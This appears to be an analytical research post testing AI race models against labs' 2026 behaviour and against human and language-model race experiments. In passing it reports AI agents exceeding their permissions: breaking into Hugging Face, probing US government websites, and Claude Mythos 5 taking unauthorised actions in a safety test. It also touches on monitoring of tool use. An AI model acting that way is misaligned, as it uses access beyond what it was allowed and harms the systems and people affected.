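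Gan's most surprising policy result is that labs slow down to the same pace as under a common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, which Gan calls open source. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward, so each lab takes into account all the danger it adds. Gan says that real releases arrive late and leave out private research. They also help foreign rivals. Gan's model leaves out misuse by people who download the released AI models, which is the harm most clearly associated with open releases so far.

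### What could be measured

Some of these inputs can already be measured, and Gan's assumption about compute growth fits recent data well. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept doubling every six months, it would grow 2,900-fold in 69 months, from about $40 billion a year to about $116 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, but the recent trend supports Gan's assumption much better for the first 18 months than for the next 51.

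The research share also looks reasonable. Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them. Training was therefore about 60% of the total, close to the 55% that Gan assigns to capability and safety research together. This input matters less than the others. When Gan assumes that racing labs choose 25% or 75% instead of 50% and refits the contest, the racing risk is 66% or 79%, and removing the contest first still accounts for at least 90% of the gap.

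Comparing labs is harder. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for customers. Its estimate of Google DeepMind's total for the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents), because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. Labs also differ from one another, although Gan assumes they are identical. Epoch AI suggests that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip many costly experiments, so they may need smaller research budgets to keep up.

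The share that goes to safety is much harder to observe. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, uses a rough staffing estimate to argue that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcount is a weak guide to compute, since a small team can run very large experiments. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research because most projects will mix the two. It proposes that labs publish the code and results of all research run on the compute they count as going to safety. A lab that used that compute for capability research would then be helping its competitors.

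The contest strength, κ, is the most important number to measure, because we need it to tell whether labs are racing for the prize or simply think the danger is small. If κ is high, a lab that falls behind should lose customers to its rivals. The companies' revenues give some hints. Epoch AI shows that Anthropic earned far less than OpenAI in 2024 but had nearly caught up by 2026, so OpenAI's early lead in revenue didn't last. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals', and also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Since Anthropic still grew 45% in a bad quarter, the market isn't winner-take-all yet, though Anthropic could be losing market share.

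Labs may still believe the competition is fierce. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its stock-market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies have legal reasons to describe every threat in such a filing, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. But in a race model, labs' beliefs determine their choices, and a filing is one of the few places where a lab has to state its beliefs.

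Release dates could show how labs react to each other. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that within days of the Chinese company Moonshot AI releasing Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3, and Google introduced new models. Some commentators think American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence confirms this. A lab can't train a new model in a few days, so only the timing of the release could have been a reaction. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand, which suggests that winning customers depends on having enough chips as well as on finishing early.

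A study of whether labs cut corners would need data on when each model finished training, how long the lab tested it, and whether testing got shorter after a rival's release. No public dataset seems to record this. Release dates alone aren't enough, because a lab may release models more often by testing each one less or by running more projects at once.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) comes closer to testing a game against a real choice. It works out whether a lab should release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first, for a series of models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Because the inputs are uncertain, it solves the game 150 times for each step between models, using different values each time. The benefit of giving defenders early access depends on how far their model is ahead of the attackers', not on how capable the models are. The study then compares the game's recommendation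 with Anthropic's decision to give defenders Mythos first. One decision isn't enough to tell which theory is right, and the game models attackers and defenders, not competing labs. But race modellers could usefully copy its practice of reporting how often the best choice changes when the inputs do.

The delay between building an AI model and releasing it may be the easiest quantity to add to the data. This is the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's game. An evaluator with employee-level access could record it for every AI model without publishing any technical secrets. If several labs allowed this, modellers could replace at least one assumed number with a measured one.

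## Did labs in 2026 behave as the models predict?

Race models predict how labs will behave when their rivals are close behind, even without measured inputs. Those predictions can be compared with the second half of 2026, when leading labs paused training, asked the government to slow everyone down, and kept releasing stronger AI models every few weeks.

### Predictions for a close race

In a one-shot game, close rivals cut corners on safety. In the public-information version of the standard model, only a lab with a clear lead takes much care. Promises to slow down have no effect, because each lab does better by breaking them.

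Dynamic models allow other outcomes. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, with the numbers used earlier and one-year periods, two tied firms race if they think the hazard is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 15%, they may either race or pace each other, depending on what each expects the other to do. A frightening event, or a public statement that rivals believed, could therefore move labs from racing to pacing.

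Both one-shot and dynamic models can predict a slowdown after a scare, so a slowdown doesn't necessarily favour the dynamic ones. In the earlier example, leaders who underestimated the danger by a third chose s = 0.5, and they would choose total safety if an accident corrected their mistake. Tan's preemption game is the exception, since he predicted that a warning shot alone would change nothing.

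The size of a slowdown is more informative. At a Nash equilibrium, the gains and losses from a little extra care almost cancel, so a lab can be slightly more careful than the model predicts and lose almost nothing. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two labs each choose a safety level of s = 0.5. If one of them raises its level to 0.55, its expected payoff falls by only 0.7%, while its rival's rises by about 10%. If it chooses total safety, its expected payoff halves. A short pause by one lab is therefore weak evidence against the one-shot models, and a long one would be strong evidence.

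### The summer pauses

OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

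The break-in was one of two reasons. The other was that on 7 August OpenAI had decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules. The company began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, and it estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

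That figure allows a rough estimate of how much safety measures slow research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab with the 20% overhead on all its research would slow down by about 9%. OpenAI had the overhead on only part of its research, but it also reported "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research systems.

Most of this looks more like repair than restraint towards a rival. OpenAI found that its test environments leaked, and it stopped the work that depended on them until it had better ones. A company with no competitors might have done the same. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the pause probably shifted some effort towards safety as well as delaying capability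 work.

Anthropic's response was harder to see. In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

This doesn't look much like labs pacing each other. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's game holds back because it can see its rival holding back, but OpenAI apparently couldn't see Anthropic's pause while making its own decision. Secrecy about internal models, which usually helps a lab cheat, hid Anthropic's restraint in this case.

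### Nine hours in September

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 16 days after describing its slowdown. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days after that, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra.

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival labs publicly agreed with each other, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At 10 a.m. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis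 of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

None of the labs promised a particular speed. Amodei's plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Amodei as expecting that progress "will still seem fast".

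Amodei also wrote that the democracies' slowdown would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. This is close to the public-information version of the standard model, in which the leader is as careful as its lead allows. Amodei puts the U.S. lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gan estimates that a delay of up to 12 months would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, so a slowdown within that limit might still leave a large risk.

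Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the labs' view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down "without some assurance" that the other won't take advantage. But assurance doesn't solve a true prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by cheating even when it knows the other will cooperate. Labs in the standard model have this incentive to cheat when enmity is high.

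If the labs lack only assurance, they are playing an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's game has this form when the hazard is between 5% and 15%. The four public endorsements of 12 September could be enough to change what happens in an assurance game, though they would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

The labs may not think the danger is high enough for that. Hubinger's estimate, a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, corresponds to a constant hazard of more than 1% a year. A hazard of 5% a year would mean a 39% chance over the decade. But the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's game is anything that permanently ends both firms' profits, which would include a ban after a bad accident. Berkowitz mentions Senator Bernie Sanders' push to make the most advanced AI illegal. A lab that thinks extinction is unlikely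 could still believe that it and its rivals face a large danger from politics.

### The second pause and the accord

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Within hours it paused again, stopping training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

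Four days later Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient.

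Because the accord sets no speed limit, Gan's model predicts that it will lower risk without slowing the race. The accord fits the one-shot models well, since rivals agreed on measures that would barely slow them and left out a speed limit, the one thing each would be tempted to cheat on. It also includes the company that sells chips to the labs, which earns more when everyone trains faster.

On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the first half of the year looks much like the corner-cutting that one-shot race models predict, and the summer pause looks like a correction forced by events.

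### Anthropic's delay

The best evidence of deliberate restraint is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, which proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

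Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next generation. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic would wait longer if it missed its standards in January, and that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, dozens of whom had already moved.

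| Period | Lab | Work it stopped | Duration | Event beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability |
| Summer | OpenAI | Largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
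| From 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents' conduct on government websites |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's contest formula gives a way to check this. Suppose three evenly matched labs compete and one finishes six weeks late. At Gan's contest strength of 0.075, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.1%, which lowers its expected value by about 3.4%, or $34 billion for a lab worth $1 trillion. If the contest strength is only 0.01, the loss is about 0.5%, or $5 billion. Both figures leave out the reduction in danger from the extra time.

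Even the larger figure may be too high, because postponing pretraining by six weeks doesn't necessarily delay the next model by six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving methods and data and training existing models in the meantime. Part of the delay also protects the company's own lead, because better security for model weights makes it harder for a rival to steal them. A selfish lab would accept some of that delay anyway. Moving 100 skilled people from capability work to safety is harder to explain by self-interest, though how much it slows the company depends on who they are and what they do next.

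Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The wait slows its research very little at present. If a new model would make research 10% faster than the previous one does, waiting two weeks loses about a day and a half of progress. The rule would matter far more if new models arrived every two weeks, because Anthropic's research would then always run one model behind. This makes the rule a better-designed brake on runaway self-improvement than its small current effect suggests.

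OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the labs to agree on those limits and have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI cited its September pause as evidence of its own restraint and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

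OpenAI answered a rival's delay with a proposal, which isn't necessarily a bad sign in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Under the pacing profile, the leader waits while the follower runs to catch up, and Anthropic's newest model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index at the time. OpenAI's behaviour would count as racing only if it caught up with Anthropic and kept going.

### Signs of racing

Releases did not slow in the autumn. 第一财经 reported on 6 November that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated at the Critical level for hacking. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

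A model's release date doesn't show when the lab trained it. Models released in October and November may have finished training before the September pause, and a lab that trains nothing new for six weeks can still release models it has already trained. Researchers at the AI Futures Project offer a stricter standard, defining pacing the frontier as moderating the time at which AI above a given capability appears. Under that definition, a pause that leaves the date unchanged isn't pacing, and the autumn's releases can't show whether the date moved.

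The labs' written safety frameworks are a second sign. These are company documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, and by 2025 the three leading labs had all left themselves a way out if competitors were less careful:

- In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment.
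- In its May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Its reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.
- In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

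The documents have since changed. The Future of Life Institute found weakened pause pledges, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework again.

Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's game only the most capable system is dangerous, so a lab behind a reckless leader doesn't make the world safer by holding back. If every lab can cause a disaster, invoking the clause raises the risk. In the earlier example, where a careful lab and a careless one both deploy, the risk was 55%. If the careful lab invokes its clause and lowers its safety level from 0.9 to its rival's 0.5, the risk rises by 20 percentage points to 75%, so Anthropic's argument that this would add little risk is wrong in that case.

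The clauses can also encourage restraint, because "We will loosen our rules if you loosen yours" is a threat, and such threats sustain restraint in a repeated game. But a threat works only if the rival would suffer from it and would see it coming. A reckless competitor may not care whether Anthropic's safeguards are strict, and the clauses include no date or procedure that would let others know when one was about to take effect.

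Labs also worked against some rules that one might have expected them to want. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. According to Axios, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company would rather have a formal policy for reporting serious incidents and called the lack of one "the big issue".

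### Law, politics and reputation

A standard race model assumes that no court can enforce an agreement between the players, and the usual recommendation is to make binding agreements possible. Real labs face a more awkward obstacle, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A pact to train weaker models, or to train them later, looks a lot like such an agreement.

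On 18 September, within a week of the endorsements, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

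Antitrust law helps to explain why each lab announced its own slowdown for its own reasons and asked the government for a rule that would bind everybody. Courts generally treat a company's independent decision as lawful, even when a competitor makes the same one. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing needs no contract either, so in theory it could be lawful. But it depends on each lab expecting the other to pace, and the subscribers sued over the public statements that might create that expectation.

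A government can solve this by imposing the rule itself, but the regulator usually found in the models was missing here. Trump had ruled out brakes on AI, and Bessent had ruled out a pause. The companies did meet with the president's approval, but the accord they signed was about audits.

Public opinion pushed towards slowing down. Berkowitz describes a public alarmed by doom scenarios and hostile to data centres, and members of Congress begging the House speaker to keep them in session 51 days before an election. Investors pushed the other way. Martin reports that AI shares fell after the 12 September statements, and adds that companies preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion have a strong reason not to slow down, whatever their leaders believe.

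OpenAI gave up the chance to list on the stock market in 2026, which Altman ruled out because the company had too much safety work to do. Curry (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that this may have given Anthropic more room for its own listing. Anthropic listed in November, less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and raised a record sum. Basu reports, though, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

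Amodei describes another force that race models leave out, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become interested in those practices. In a model, some kinds of safety would then bring no competitive disadvantage, or even an advantage. This resembles the evolutionary game, where players copy whoever is doing well. Amodei concedes that the approach works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby induces others to race towards superintelligence too, and thinks the safety standard at the "top" is far too low.

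### Four ways to read the record

The labs may have held back because they became frightened. Holding back had real costs, the staff moves are hard to explain as done for show, and Anthropic's November delay did not follow an accident. But every earlier slowdown followed an embarrassing incident and lasted only weeks, and a lab in a one-shot race could slow down for that long without giving up its chance of winning.

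Another possibility is that the statements were cheap talk, meaning that making them had no direct consequences for the speaker. This fits the nine hours in September fairly well. A lab risks especially little by asking for regulation when the government has already said no. Cheap talk doesn't explain the training delays, unless they didn't change any important dates.

Sacks suggested regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by burdening smaller competitors. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would prove his point. Both have since slowed down to some extent. Amodei's proposals would also let states pass stricter laws than a federal one, and he opposes letting compliance with AI rules shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would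 normally want the opposite on both. But he supports export controls on chips, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and OpenAI's lobbying against audits is evidence that at least one lab tries to shape rules in its own favour.

The last possibility is that labs slow down when they are in a strong position. Anthropic postponed pretraining when it had the top-ranked model and new money from investors, and the public-information model predicts that such a lab will be the careful one. OpenAI's summer pause fits less well, because Anthropic led the public rankings then, but OpenAI had Astra in reserve and may have thought it was ahead.

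The four readings differ about 2027:

| Reading | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Fear of a shared danger | Labs delay training without an incident first, and for longer as models get stronger. Anthropic extends its delay if it misses its own standards. |
| Cheap talk | Pretraining restarts in January whatever the state of security and alignment. Pauses come only after publicised accidents. |
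| Regulatory capture | Labs support costly audits that small rivals can't afford, and oppose liability and stricter state laws. |
| Use of a lead | Delays shorten when a rival overtakes, and the lab in front does most of the waiting. |

An on-time restart in January would be weak evidence for or against the models, since Anthropic might have met its standards by then. A better test would come if a rival moved clearly ahead before Anthropic had finished its work on security and alignment. If Anthropic still waited, it would be giving up far more than the one-shot models allow. Outsiders could recognise this only if they knew when each lab had planned to start training and why it changed the date. So far, the main account of Anthropic's delay comes from its chief executive.

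## Do people racing in experiments behave as the models predict?

Experimenters can set the rules of a race, pay people to take part and record every choice, which nobody can do with real labs. Experiments are therefore a good way to test the models' assumption that players work out which choice pays best and then make it. They are a poorer guide to how labs behave, because the players are usually individuals competing for small sums.

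### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the evolutionary race game of Han and colleagues into an online experiment. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

Each player ran an imaginary company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them.

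Playing Unsafe therefore earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did. The risk came only at the end, when the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had been Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round and could not suffer a setback.

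Players who never change their choice can expect these scores:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players do slightly better if both play Unsafe. When it is 60% or 90%, they do much better if both play Safe, but a player can still gain by cheating a little. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe wins by half a step and faces a risk of only 10%. That player expects about 99 points, compared with 59 from always playing Safe.

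Fernández Domingos and Han's model of the race adds a fourth strategy to the three in the evolutionary game, a copycat that starts with Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which later used this game to test language models, reports the model's predictions at its main setting. Players should choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%.

The collapse at 90% happens because winning is so risky that losing the race earns more than tying. A copycat that opens with Safe falls half a step behind an Unsafe rival and stays there, so it loses and never faces the risk. It earns about 17 points on average, compared with 7 for a player who ties with that rival.

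### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected people who like gambling to choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip bets, from a certain 28 points to a bet paying either 2 or 70, but that choice didn't predict how they raced.

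The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. It chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

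The predicted fall from 98% to 2% didn't happen at all. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the model's players much less responsive to earnings. At the main setting, players who compare two strategies almost always switch to one that earns 5 points more. At the best-fitting setting, they switch to one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

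This is a problem for models that rely on sharp thresholds, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms prefer pacing as soon as the hazard passes 5%. If people who run labs behave like the players in these experiments, crossing such a threshold would change their behaviour gradually or hardly at all.

The best-known results come from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. It estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice depend on what has happened in the race so far.

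- **The rival's last move** has a coefficient of 0.607, which means that an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds by 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 65% of the time.
- **Position** has a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, if both players were Safe in the previous round. A player one step behind would choose Unsafe 57% of the time instead of 50%.
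- **The player's own first move** has a coefficient of 0.217. Someone who opened with Unsafe would choose it 55% of the time later on instead of 50%, though this result falls just short of the usual standard for significance.

The paper's title stresses falling behind, but that is the shakiest of these findings. The effect of position depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the following chances for a player one step behind, if a player who was level would choose Unsafe half the time:

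| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Only the player Unsafe | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% |

Players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe again after choosing it themselves. A simpler analysis, which gives position a single overall effect, finds no significant effect. Position is also hard to interpret because players can only get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders include many people who would have chosen Unsafe anyway.

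The influence of the rival's last move is better supported, but its size is uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient drops to 0.282 and just misses statistical significance. The strongest predictor in that analysis is the player's own last move. Players tended to alternate, switching to Safe after choosing Unsafe. None of these variables predicts individual moves well. When *Humans Are More Diverse* used five of them to predict the human players' next moves, the predictions scored 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

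### Which modelling choices survive

These results favour models in which rivals can see and respond to each other's moves, which the standard model doesn't allow. People partly copied each other, like the copycats in the evolutionary game. Copying can lead to restraint as easily as recklessness, because a Safe move also makes the next Safe move more likely.

The results count against the assumption that players find the most profitable choice, at least over a race of about nine rounds. They also give little support to the idea that reckless behaviour comes from the risk appetite of whoever is in charge. The evidence on the second point is limited, because a single bet over pennies is a crude measure of attitudes to risk.

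The finding about falling behind is partly due to the experiment's rules. A player who is certain to lose earns more from Unsafe in every round and will never face a setback, so that player has no incentive to be careful. The researchers suggest that fear of falling behind explains the behaviour, but a calm player who had given up on the prize would do the same. A real lab that is behind can harm itself and others, as the incidents of 2026 showed, so its incentives favour recklessness less strongly.

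The experiment keeps other simplifications of the evolutionary game. One person plays each company, safety is a choice between two buttons, and a player's setback harms no one else. The players also know the exact risk, which no lab does.

Every group also faced a rival under the same rules. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. It shows how people behave in a race after being told they are in one.

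### Patent races

Economists have run laboratory races for much longer, mostly to study companies competing for a patent. Players in these experiments spend money to move faster, but their choices don't endanger anyone. The results can therefore help predict how hard AI labs will compete, but they provide little evidence about how careful the labs will be.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which the distance between competitors determines how much each invests. Most of the model's predictions about that distance failed. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason.

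A newer experiment matched the theory more closely. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players choose no effort, low effort or high effort in each round until one of them reached a target. If both invested, each also learned something from the other's research. In the equilibrium, tied players both make a high effort, while a player two or more steps behind gives up and the leader relaxes. Players did try hardest when tied, and leaders tried harder than followers. Their choices also moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, which suggests that practice helps, but labs get little practice because they can't repeat the same race.

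Participants who fell behind in Kassab and Xie's experiment eased off, while some of those who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's took more risks. The difference makes sense because speed costs money in the first game and earns money in the second. Real labs face both situations. A lab that has fallen behind may decide that the next huge training run isn't worth the cost, and may also skip a test that would delay its product. A model with a single variable, whether effort or safety, would miss one of these responses.

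Kassab and Xie also review two older experiments. In Silipo (2005), players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finishing line. That is a bad sign for agreements between closely matched labs that believe a finish line is near. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) found that players responded less to changes in the rules than the exact equilibrium predicts. A theory in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, fitted much better. Fernández Domingos and Han needed a similar correction, so the problem is probably not peculiar to one game.

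### Language models as players

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on seven language models that each played Fernández Domingos and Han's race against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

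GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but it chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. The people also varied much more. The study sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. As the first table shows, this is close to the best joint result for two players who stick to one choice. One might expect this when the same model controls both companies, since each player's rival reasons exactly as it does, but real labs can't assume that about their rivals.

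The researchers tested whether a model could follow the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and correctly updated that state after a move 22% of the time. A model can therefore give sensible-looking answers in every round while losing track of who is ahead.

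Qwen's play also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words. They replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through several stories. Switching stories changed the rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did.

Today's leading models would surely track a nine-round game better than Qwen does, so that weakness may not last. A deeper problem with using simulated agents as stand-ins for labs is that whoever runs the simulation has to decide how bold the chief executive is, and that choice can determine the result. For five of the seven models, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt describing the executive's appetite for risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points.

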